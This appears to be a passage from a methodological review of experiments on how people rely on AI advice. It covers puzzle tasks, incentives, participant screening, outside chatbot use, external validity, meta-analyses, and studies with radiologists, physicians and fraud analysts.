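The framework paper also works through a published trip-planning study that paid a bonus for each accurate answer. One alternative was to pay more for right answers when the AI was wrong, which would discourage blind copying. Kaur and colleagues decided against this because the researchers wanted to measure how people naturally rely on an AI, and the extra pay would have trained participants to rely on it well. The framework is a sensible checklist, but applying it to finished studies can't show whether it makes participants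 behave more like real decision-makers.

Pay can change reliance. It did in the maze experiments, and so did pay combined with feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Kaur and colleagues contrast the maze result with an experiment in which the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model. The two results may be compatible, because someone can check an answer more carefully for more money without trusting the AI any more or less.

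The $3 bonus in the alien experiments was a weak incentive because only the top performer in each condition received it. In the second 2024 experiment, the eight prizes totaled $24, or less than 8 cents per participant. Someone who expected to finish in the middle had almost no financial reason to check one more rule.

The published description also leaves open whether "top-performing" meant the highest average score or the most aliens treated correctly. Participants who assumed the second would have had good reason to copy the AI's advice. At 10 seconds per alien, a copier gets through 120 aliens in 20 minutes and earns about 84 points, while a careful solver who takes 41 seconds per alien and averages 0.80 points earns about 23. The copier wouldn't be excluded for rushing, because that rule applied only to answers given in under three seconds.

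A large, well-designed bonus would give participants more reason to be accurate, but it would not make them answerable for their mistakes as a doctor is. Participants keep the $7 base pay however many aliens they give the wrong medicine, and no one asks them to justify a prescription. A doctor who harms someone may have to explain the mistake to the patient, to colleagues or in court. The scoring also treats all wrong medicines alike, whereas a doctor may accept many small errors to avoid a fatal one.

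Responsibility may make people more critical of advice rather than simply better at using it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people examine information more critically when they are more accountable, which draws their attention to an algorithm's imperfections. A high but imperfect accuracy rate might then do less to encourage reliance. If so, accountable people could reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, and an experiment with a small bonus would be misleading about how often they reject either kind.

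### Who is left after the practice puzzles

Swaroop and colleagues kept the practice test in 2025, and the table shows how many people it removed from the 2024 and 2025 experiments.

| Experiment | Started | Failed practice | Share who failed | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 207 | 44 | 21% | 159 |
| Second, 2024 | 403 | 75 | 19% | 316 |
| First, 2025 | 207 | 52 | 25% | 147 |
| Second, 2025 | 652 | 112 | 17% | 526 |
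| All four | 1,469 | 283 | 19% | 1,148 |

Nearly one in five recruits could not do the task well enough to take part. They left before the main session, so neither the AI's advice nor the timers could have caused them to fail, and the comparisons between conditions remain fair. The 38 people removed later for rushing or long pauses are a slightly greater concern in principle, because a timer could make someone rush, but they were only about 3 per cent of those who passed.

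The exclusions matter more for estimates of how common overreliance is. In the second 2024 experiment, people with AI-before and timers accepted 59 per cent of faulty recommendations. Including the 19 per cent who failed practice would have put the rate somewhere between 48 per cent, if they had accepted none, and 67 per cent, if they had accepted all. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since people who can't follow the rules can't use them to find the AI's mistakes.

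The estimated effect of time pressure could change too. Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points among those who passed, but people who can't check the advice might copy it equally often with or without a timer. The average effect for all recruits would then be about 15 points.

Screening also removes many of the people whom the AI could help most. Someone who picks medicines at random scores 0.30 on average, because one of the five is worth 1 point and another 0.5. That person would score 0.70 by copying the AI. This is a far larger gain than a good solver could make, although it isn't complementarity, because the person would only match the AI. The average benefit among people who passed may therefore underestimate the benefit for those who were turned away.

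Passing three practice puzzles with feedback is not the same as professional training, although employers also screen people, for example to make sure a doctor can read a treatment plan. Researchers can make the difference easier to judge by reporting how close the excluded participants came to passing and by letting a random sample of them continue.

### Participants who bring their own chatbot

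Online participants may also have help the experimenter doesn't know about. Logic puzzles are especially vulnerable because everything needed to solve them is on the screen. A participant can copy the symptoms and rules into a chatbot, or a program can complete the whole study with no person involved.

This is most damaging in the group that is supposed to have no AI. Suppose people really average 0.60 alone and 0.72 with the experimenter's AI, and an outside model solves every puzzle. If 20 per cent of the unaided group use such a model, their average becomes

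0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68.

People who already have an adviser may feel less need for another. If only 5 per cent of them use the outside model, their average becomes 0.734. The measured benefit of the experimenter's AI then falls from 0.12 to about 0.05, because the researchers are partly comparing one AI with another.

Outside help also distorts the overreliance rate. Someone with a perfect solver in another window rejects every faulty recommendation and appears to have excellent judgement. Splitting participants by overreliance would put all such people in the low-overreliance half for the whole session. This could produce stable differences between people, and complementarity in that half, even if nobody was good at checking the AI.

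A within-subjects design only partly protects against participants using an outside model. A participant who uses one equally in both conditions scores equally high in each, which dilutes the measured effect without reversing it. But if the participant uses it only when the experimenter's AI is unavailable, subtracting one score from the other does not remove the error.

The simplest safeguard is to forbid outside help and ask about it afterwards. Jones and colleagues did both, and told participants that admitting it would not affect their compensation. They excluded 1 of 140 students in the first experiment and 3 of 144 in the second for consulting outside sources, or 1.4 per cent overall. This figure counts only people who admitted it. The students also came from a university subject pool, so the figure may not apply to paid online workers.

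The students' scores are better evidence. In the first experiment, the highest score on the 30 opening questions was 67 per cent, although the researchers say the model behind their chatbot can answer them correctly. Nobody in the final sample could have relied on a similar model for most of the questions, but someone who looked up two or three answers would not stand out.

Known answers therefore help researchers detect outside help, as well as making it more useful to participants. If the puzzles are hard enough that perfect scores are rare, researchers can look for unexpected ones. A group average is much less informative. The untimed group without AI in the second 2024 experiment averaged 0.66, which could mean that everyone worked alone, or that a quarter of them got perfect scores with outside help and the rest averaged 0.55.

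Common checks for careless participants are poorly suited to detecting chatbot use. One of Jones's attention checks was to count the r's in "strawberry". This identifies people who aren't reading, but a current language model can answer such questions too. Speed limits mostly catch people who click at random. Copying an alien puzzle into a chatbot and reading the reply might take half a minute, well within the 86 seconds that the untimed group without AI spent on each puzzle.

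Practice tests can increase the share of participants who use outside help. Failing the alien practice puzzles cut a person's pay from $7 to $2, so cheating paid best at this stage. If one recruit in five fails, but the 5 per cent who use a chatbot all pass, chatbot users make up about 6 per cent of the remaining sample. In a study like Lage's, which kept 367 of 900 people, they could make up 12 per cent.

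Showing the rules as an image makes copying them less convenient, but a participant can still give a screenshot to a model that reads images. Tight time limits make outside help harder to use, but they also change how people rely on the experimenter's AI. A more reliable option is to have some participants solve the same puzzles in a supervised room without their phones. If the online group given no AI does much better than the supervised group, and the groups are otherwise similar, the researchers have reason to doubt that the online group worked alone.

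## Comparing results across tasks

Changing the format of an experiment can change how much people rely on advice, even when the task stays the same. Applying results from an alien puzzle to an emergency room changes the task too, which raises the question of external validity, or how far a result holds beyond the study that produced it.

### An alien puzzle and an emergency room

*Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) quotes a widely used definition by Shadish and colleagues, under which external validity depends on whether a causal relationship holds across changes in people, settings, treatments and outcome measures. A good test case is Swaroop and colleagues' clearest result, that time pressure raised the overreliance rate from 0.41 to 0.59 when the AI's advice appeared with the question.

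| | Alien experiment | Emergency room |
|---|---|---|
| People | Online workers who passed three practice puzzles | Trained doctors |
| Treatment | A clock recommending 60 seconds per alien, and an AI that gives the best answer 60 per cent of the time | Waiting patients and interruptions, and an AI that is probably right more often |
| Outcome | Share of faulty recommendations that match the final answer | Harm to patients, including harm from delay |
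| Setting | One person at a screen that shows every relevant fact | A team with missing facts, who can order another test |

These differences affect reliance in different directions. Medical knowledge should help doctors reject bad advice, but they may stop checking an AI that is rarely wrong. A doctor who is unsure can also order a scan, whereas a participant has to choose one of five medicines immediately.

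Fixing one difference may not help much while the others remain. For example, an experimenter could recruit emergency doctors to treat the aliens, but their knowledge of human patients would not help them spot a bad recommendation.

### Size, direction and mechanism

A hospital that expects hurrying its doctors to raise their overreliance by about as much as in the alien experiment would find it hard to state the size of that increase precisely. Suppose unhurried doctors accept 5 per cent of faulty recommendations. Adding the 18 percentage points from the alien experiment gives 23 per cent for hurried doctors, multiplying by the same ratio (0.59/0.41) gives about 7 per cent, and keeping the same odds ratio gives about 10 per cent. The alien data fit all three calculations equally well.

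A more cautious hospital might assume only that time pressure increases overreliance. Knowing the direction of the effect is enough for some decisions, such as choosing the better of two screen layouts.

Time pressure can increase reliance on AI in one task and reduce it in another, even when the mechanism is the same. Swaroop attributed the effect of time pressure to hurried people anchoring on the AI's answer. But if a hospital's software hides the recommendation behind two clicks, hurried doctors may never see it and so copy it less. A similar effect may explain why a time limit didn't measurably increase acceptance of wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments.

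*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reports a suggestion that experimenters testing a theory should put internal validity first, while those looking for empirical regularities may need to care more about external validity. On this view, puzzles are well suited to testing whether anchoring can make people copy an AI, but not to estimating how often doctors do so.

### Predicting the AI's answer or giving one's own

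In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether results from one task predict results from another. They compared a task in which people make the decision themselves with a proxy task, by which they mainly meant one in which people predict what an AI will decide. Researchers often use such prediction tasks to evaluate explanations.

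In both experiments, participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food and judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, explained its advice by either showing four example photographs of plates it classed as similar or listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw examples in one half of the session and ingredients in the other, in counterbalanced order.

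In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people gave their own answers. Of these, 65 saw recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Giving one's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with examples (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Share preferring the AI that gave examples | 62% | 37% |
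| Accuracy on the AI's errors, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on the AI's errors, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The preferred explanation reversed between tasks. Both differences in trust were significant, but in opposite directions. Based on the published test statistics, they were more than three standard errors apart. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

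The differences in trust are small, however, and the last two rows matter more for reliance. In the prediction task, neither type of explanation was clearly better for accuracy. When people made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they were right 15 percentage points more often when its explanations used examples. They still trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients.

The experiments differed in more than the question. People predicting the AI's answer could see the true fat content, and they earned $2 instead of $5. The team also didn't randomly assign people to the two tasks.

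Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can ignore it when making their own decision. In a follow-up, 11 people talked through their reasoning while making their own decisions, and 8 preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. The team suspects that talking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations. The result fits the theory, though the 11 were mostly graduate students and the earlier participants were online workers.

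The finding makes it harder to apply the early alien studies to decision-making, and Buçinca's team names Lage's work as an example of the prediction approach. It doesn't count against Swaroop's version in the same way, because those participants choose a medicine themselves and can ignore the red box. It also doesn't show how well either version predicts behaviour at work, because the "actual" task had online workers guess the fat content of food in photographs.

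### Law questions and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked each of 400 people to answer two logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again.

The form of the advice varied between people. A control group saw an answer with an explanation. The second group also saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information, and the third saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw an argument or calculation that didn't state the answer.

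For the jars, whether advice was helpful depended on the participant's first guess, because a bad estimate can still improve on a worse one. The researchers also had to decide how far people must move towards the advice to count as relying on it. The table uses their middle definition, more than halfway, and leaves out cases where the first answer already agreed with the advice.

| | Law: followed helpful advice | Law: followed unhelpful advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice |
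|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

All three changes made people follow unhelpful advice less often in both tasks, although some of the reductions on the jars could be due to chance. The effect on helpful advice was less consistent. Leaving the answer unstated made people follow helpful advice only slightly less on the law questions but a lot less on the jars, where they then followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often.

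That difference may come from the treatment, which has the same name in both tasks but requires different kinds of work. On the law questions, the model's output gave reasons for an option without naming it. On the jar problems, the researchers deleted the last step of the calculation, so participants had to do the arithmetic themselves.

Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio significantly on the law questions (p = 0.04) but not on the jars (p = 0.4). Bo and colleagues describe the improvement as specific to the law task, but they don't report a test of the difference between tasks, and the disclaimer may work equally well in both. Its effect on following unhelpful advice was 12 points in one task and 8 in the other. Its effect on following helpful advice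 differed between tasks by 11 points, which is only about one standard error by a rough calculation.

Which task produced more overreliance depends on how overreliance is defined. In the control group, people moved at least slightly towards unhelpful advice on the jars 85 per cent of the time, but adopted it almost completely only 32 per cent of the time. The law-question figure of 56 per cent lies between the two.

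The experiment also used only two law questions and two jars, so any difference in results between the tasks could come from those four items rather than the tasks themselves. Bo and colleagues warn that interventions tested on one task may not work on another.

### Revealing the advice in stages

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares law questions with visual matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. The first study was within-subjects, with 27 master's students. For each matrix, a student answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after each of these two steps.

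Accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 per cent) after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

Because each student went through all the stages on the same puzzle, the researchers could see which piece of information came before a change of mind. But the explanation always came last, and counterbalancing isn't possible when one stage builds on another. Students who had already committed to an answer twice may have been reluctant to change it. Part of the first rise could also come from looking at the puzzle a second time, since no group got a second look without advice.

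The team then tested matrices and law questions in two between-subjects studies, with 100 and 80 students. Each student answered ten questions and saw six right and four wrong AI answers. The table shows the share of right answers and, in brackets, how often students corrected the AI when it was wrong.

| What students saw | Matrices | Law questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | Not tested |
| AI's answer with the model's explanation | 57.0% (16.2%) | 72.5% (47.5%) |
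| AI's answer with a probability for each option | 60.5% (37.5%) | 47.0% (35.0%) |
| AI's answer with an expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% (36.2%) |

On the matrices, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of AI support. The staged study also found no measurable benefit from explanations. On the law questions, the model's explanations led to higher accuracy than every other kind of support (p < 0.001), and accuracy was 48.5 per cent when participants saw only the AI's answer.

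Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the law questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the matrices. The probabilities also came from different systems, and on the law questions the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

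The researchers also prompted the model differently, asking it to explain its choice for the matrices but to comment on every option for the law questions. If students saw those comments, they had material for arguing against the AI's answer that students doing the matrices didn't have. The difference between visual and verbal reasoning might then have little to do with the result.

The comparison between types of support on the matrices also has a weakness, because students who saw different types of support could have been solving different puzzles. The team picked puzzles for each condition so that the AI got six out of ten right, rather than altering the models' answers.

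Results differ even among studies that use law questions, so the subject of the questions alone doesn't predict whether explanations will help. Bansal's team found that explanations didn't help people do better with an AI on LSAT questions. Cohen reused expert explanations from that study, but found that the model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the AI's answer alone.

### Averages over hundreds of results

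A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and can show whether an effect varies with the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures complementarity as the performance of people with AI minus that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The average was −0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval: −0.39 to −0.07), so the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

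When two measured scores are close, using the better one as the benchmark makes the comparison slightly too strict. Chance partly determines which score is higher, so the higher score tends to be an overestimate. This could account for a small part of the average loss.

The average also hides enormous variation. About 98 per cent of the variation between the results on complementarity reflected real differences between studies and not chance. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether features of the experiments could explain it:

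- When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.
- Tasks with a fixed set of options had an average loss of 0.27. Tasks in which people created something, such as text or an image, had an average gain of 0.19. The gain could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.
- The type of data, the type of AI and the year of publication also mattered.
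- Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence, the type of participant and the division of labour made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

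Alien puzzles didn't fit this pattern. People scored at most 0.66 alone and the AI scored 0.70, so people with AI advice should have scored below 0.70. Every AI-before and AI-after group in Swaroop's 2024 experiments averaged between 0.72 and 0.79. One likely reason is that people could check the AI's answer against the alien rules, even if they couldn't have found it as reliably themselves, while people judging whether a hotel review is fake have no such rules. Whatever the cause, the alien puzzle is a poor guide to how often people and AI complement each other elsewhere.

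Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) found a similar pattern in a later meta-analysis of generative AI, which covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI's score alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. The studies hardly overlap with those in the first analysis, so this is a useful replication. However, AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each of three stages.

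The two analyses differ on some of the features. In the second analysis, gains over people working alone were larger with explanations and smaller for online crowdworkers than for other participants. If crowdworkers really benefit less, experiments that recruit them will understate how much AI helps other people. But crowdworkers also tend to do different tasks from doctors or students, and the researchers say their analysis can't separate the effects of such overlapping features.

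Neither analysis shows how well findings about reliance from puzzle studies would transfer to other tasks. Both compare scores, which can rise because people copy more advice or because they judge it more accurately. The 2026 analysis also leaves out experiments with simulated AI, such as those using the alien puzzles and the mazes.

### Which tasks researchers have studied

A meta-analysis can only cover tasks that researchers have chosen to study. In their survey, Lai and colleagues found that researchers often choose tasks because data are available. Many use the task of predicting whether defendants will reoffend, for which there are popular public datasets, while few study hiring. The survey classifies the alien tasks as artificial, along with counting jellybeans and predicting broken glass.

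Tasks within the same subject can be very different. Medicine, for example, covers both diagnosing cancer and annotating a doctor's notes. Lai and colleagues propose describing tasks by four features instead of by subject: how much is at stake, how much expertise they require, whether the right answer is a matter of opinion, and whether the AI imitates human judgement or looks for patterns that people may miss. An alien prescription differs from a bail decision on at least three of these, since it has low stakes, needs no expertise and contains no hidden pattern for the AI to find.

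The more recent review by Raees and Papangelis suggests that participants still vary little, though many studies have samples of a reasonable size. Of the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 used novices. Seven were about education, seven about business or other work, and five about leisure, sport or the arts. The average study had about 309 participants.

The studies are even harder to compare because they measure different things. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so some interventions may look successful only because nobody checked whether people also rejected good advice. Raees and Papangelis recommend testing whether the same measures give similar results when similar people do different tasks, which is close to what Bo and colleagues did.

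### Sampling tasks deliberately

Almaatouq and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious remedy. Researchers would list the ways experiments can differ and sample systematically from the combinations, instead of running one experiment and arguing about how far it generalises. For AI advice, the list could start with Lai's four features and add the AI's accuracy and how hard its advice is to check.

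Using several tasks helps for the same statistical reason as using many puzzles. Suppose a clearer layout raises scores by 0.05 on average across tasks, but its effect varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.05. A study of 710 people on one task would typically misestimate that average by about 0.05. Dividing the same 710 people among ten tasks, with 71 on each, would reduce the typical error to about 0.017.

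Researchers could also use those ten tasks to estimate how much the effect varies from task to task, which they couldn't do with only one. If the variation follows a bell curve, the layout in this example would lower scores on about 16 per cent of tasks. A hospital would need to know whether its own task is likely to be one of them, and it can't learn that from even a precise average.

Answering that question requires finding out which features of a task matter. Testing every combination of six features with two levels each would take 64 tasks. At 71 people per task, a within-subjects study would need 4,544 participants and cost about $32,000 at Swaroop's rate of $7 each. A between-subjects study, at 282 people per task, would need 18,048 and cost about $126,000. Building 64 tasks with known answers and comparable advice could be the harder part. Researchers could save money by giving each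 person several tasks, but Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their opinion of an AI from one task to the next.

When there are fewer tasks than relevant features, the data alone can't show which features cause the differences in results. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) addresses this problem for experiments run at several sites. It calculates a range of possible effects at a new site under different assumptions, for instance that combinations of features matter less than each feature by itself. The paper illustrates the method by leaving out one country at a time and calculating a range for it from the others. Researchers who study AI advice could do the same with tasks, and if results from nine tasks can't predict the tenth, they probably can't predict how people rely on AI advice in an emergency room.

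The harder problem is that researchers can't sample every combination of task features. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) sets out a method in which a study's conclusions extend only over the factors whose levels the experimenter samples at random. The method assumes that these levels can vary independently, but in real decisions they are often correlated. Lai and colleagues note, for example, that high-stakes tasks usually require expertise. Some combinations are also unethical to test, such as giving doctors deliberately bad advice about a random sample of patients. Researchers could learn a lot about how people rely on advice in puzzles by using 64 of them, but all 64 would be low-stakes tasks with known answers.

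A smaller version of the proposal would still improve on most current studies. An experimenter could keep the alien puzzle and change one feature at a time, such as by hiding some symptoms so that even a careful solver can't be certain. If time pressure raised overreliance by a similar amount with and without the hidden symptoms, missing information would be a weaker reason to doubt that the result applies to doctors. If the effect disappeared with the symptoms hidden, one additional experiment would have been enough to find a limit to the result.

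## Evidence from professionals and from systems in use

Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why alien puzzles may be a poor guide to professional work. Participants' prior knowledge doesn't help them with the puzzles, and nobody comes to harm. Participants can also check any recommendation against the rules on the screen. In their 2025 paper, they note that people may need other strategies when they can't verify the advice.

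Another limit is that every alien is new, so participants may always be reasoning slowly and deliberately. Asking for a first answer before showing the advice is partly meant to make people reason that way, so it may help puzzle solvers less than it helps a doctor who recognises most cases at a glance. But it could also backfire with doctors. Swaroop and colleagues cite work on clinical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues, which suggests that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to advice, including good advice.

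### The same radiologists with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. They used a slider to give their own probability for each disease and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

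Radiologists vary a lot in skill and charge a lot for their time, so a between-subjects experiment would have been too expensive unless the effect was very large. The team used three within-subjects designs instead, each with a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | What each one did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 159 | Read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, with no repeats | Never saw the same patient with and without AI |
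| Second | 33 | Read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions | Might remember a patient or the AI's estimate |
| Third | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then again with it | The AI always came with a second look |

In the second design, at least two weeks passed before a radiologist saw the same patient's case again. To check whether this was long enough, the team tested whether old AI estimates still influenced the radiologists. Radiologists moved towards the AI's estimate when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Although a break can make someone forget one X-ray among dozens, it wouldn't make a puzzle solver forget a useful shortcut.

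The three designs gave similar results. Agarwal and colleagues also compared participants in the first two designs using only each person's first condition, which removes carryover between conditions. The result did not differ significantly from the main one. But this comparison divides 192 people among four conditions, so it could easily miss a moderate difference.

The radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the software, but the team found no sign that the order of conditions affected the quality of their diagnoses. Swaroop's participants, by contrast, seem to have kept the habits they formed under time pressure. One likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists had an established way of reading X-rays and did not learn to hurry in any condition.

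### Why good predictions didn't help on average

The AI was better than 78 per cent of the radiologists at telling patients with a disease from patients without it, but seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did take the estimates into account, since the average gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent when they could see the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

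The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when the estimated probability of a disease was close to zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident that a disease was absent. This finding is weaker because the team sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided estimate, so regression to the mean could produce some of the pattern even if the AI had no effect. Sorting by the AI's estimate avoids this problem because that estimate is the same on both readings.

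To explain the pattern, the team fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources of information. Odds here are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × AI's evidence + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI as an independent second opinion.

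Suppose that 15 per cent of patients have a disease. Without the AI, a radiologist would put one patient's chance at 10 per cent, while a well-calibrated AI's estimate is 40 per cent. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the right answer would be about 30 per cent. The model predicts that the radiologist will say 17 per cent after seeing the AI's estimate, which would be too small an adjustment. But the AI's estimate may be based on the same faint shadow that the radiologist has already considered, in which case the right answer might still be about 10 per cent and the radiologist would have adjusted too much.

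So the same person can give an AI too little weight in general and still follow it when its advice adds nothing. Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between relying on an AI too little and relying on it at the wrong times. On the alien puzzle, a participant can settle a disagreement by checking the rules instead of weighing two uncertain opinions.

Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the radiology study used the averaged opinions of five experienced specialists as the correct answers. When the team used the averaged opinions of the other participants instead, the AI beat only 43 per cent of radiologists. By this standard, AI still didn't help on average, but it was no longer true that most radiologists would have done better by copying it.

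### Whether higher stakes would have made them more careful

The X-rays came from past patients, so the radiologists couldn't harm anyone. Agarwal and colleagues provide two pieces of evidence on whether this mattered.

Some participants, chosen at random, were offered the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference to the results. In the maze experiments, higher pay did reduce overreliance. The difference may arise because a participant who keeps working on a maze will eventually find the exit, whereas a radiologist can study an ambiguous shadow for longer without learning anything more.

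The team also compared participants with the radiologists who had first read the same X-rays as part of the patients' care. Both groups disagreed with the specialists about 19 per cent of the time. The difference rounded to zero at three decimal places, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of more than about 3 points is unlikely. However, software converted the original written reports into yes-or-no answers, and its mistakes could make the original readers look worse than they were.

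This is good evidence that radiologists in an experiment read X-rays about as carefully as radiologists at work. However, the comparison covers only readings without AI. A radiologist who is equally careful in both settings might still be less willing to accept a machine's advice at work, where a patient could sue.

### Deliberately wrong advice and experience

Agarwal's team used a real AI, with whatever errors it made. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues instead gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a purported AI, some of them deliberately wrong, as puzzle experimenters do. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks.

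AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Experience | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, those with more than 15 years of experience did much better than the others, but on average they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

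These figures don't show how many mistakes the advice caused, because they include no unaided ratings of the same mammograms. As with Shaw and Nave's trick questions, some of the wrong answers would probably have occurred without the advice, since radiologists can disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories even when they work unaided.

The evidence that experience matters is stronger for cases where the AI suggested too high a category. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow these suggestions than moderately experienced (p = 0.044) or very experienced ones (p = 0.009). But only five radiologists were very experienced, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

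A later analysis of Agarwal's data by Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from AI. The two results are compatible because experienced radiologists may reject more bad advice but have less to gain from good advice, leaving the average benefit about the same. A study that reports only the average benefit can't separate these two effects.

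Neither study compares professionals with laypeople, since even an inexperienced radiologist has medical training. Swaroop's team cites work by Gaube and colleagues suggesting that experts may behave much like online participants, but notes that this may not hold under time pressure. The pathology experiment described earlier offers some support for that caveat, because time pressure moved its participants slightly further towards the AI's estimates, but it had no lay group for comparison.

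### Physicians with language models

Unlike a radiology AI that outputs a number, a chatbot gives an argument that a doctor can question. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, or with the usual sources alone. The physicians had to decide what to do next for a patient, and there were often several defensible answers. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They did not score significantly higher than GPT-4 by itself.

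The extra time could explain some of the gain, since a doctor who spends longer on a case may think of more to write down. The trial also measured only the overall effect of access to GPT-4. It included no planted errors, so it can't show how often physicians accepted GPT-4's mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Despite this training, that group scored 14 points lower than the other group after statistical adjustment.

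That average covers all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about 28 points. The comparable gap between right and wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was 40 points, but the two studies scored answers differently, so the smaller loss isn't evidence that physicians are more resistant to wrong advice. In both studies, participants did worse when the advice was wrong, and random assignment makes it clear that the wrong advice was the cause.

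Both trials used written cases and models that are now old. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians might check it less often.

### Making a fraud experiment more realistic

Most comparisons between simple and realistic experiments involve different people doing different jobs. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating the effect of realism by repeating an earlier study with the same three professional fraud analysts and the same online retailer, but with a task more like the analysts' work.

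The retailer's software approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, leaving the uncertain cases to analysts. In the earlier study, by Jesus and colleagues, half of the orders were fraudulent, and analysts could only approve or reject each order. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true fraud rate of 15 per cent and let analysts refer an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

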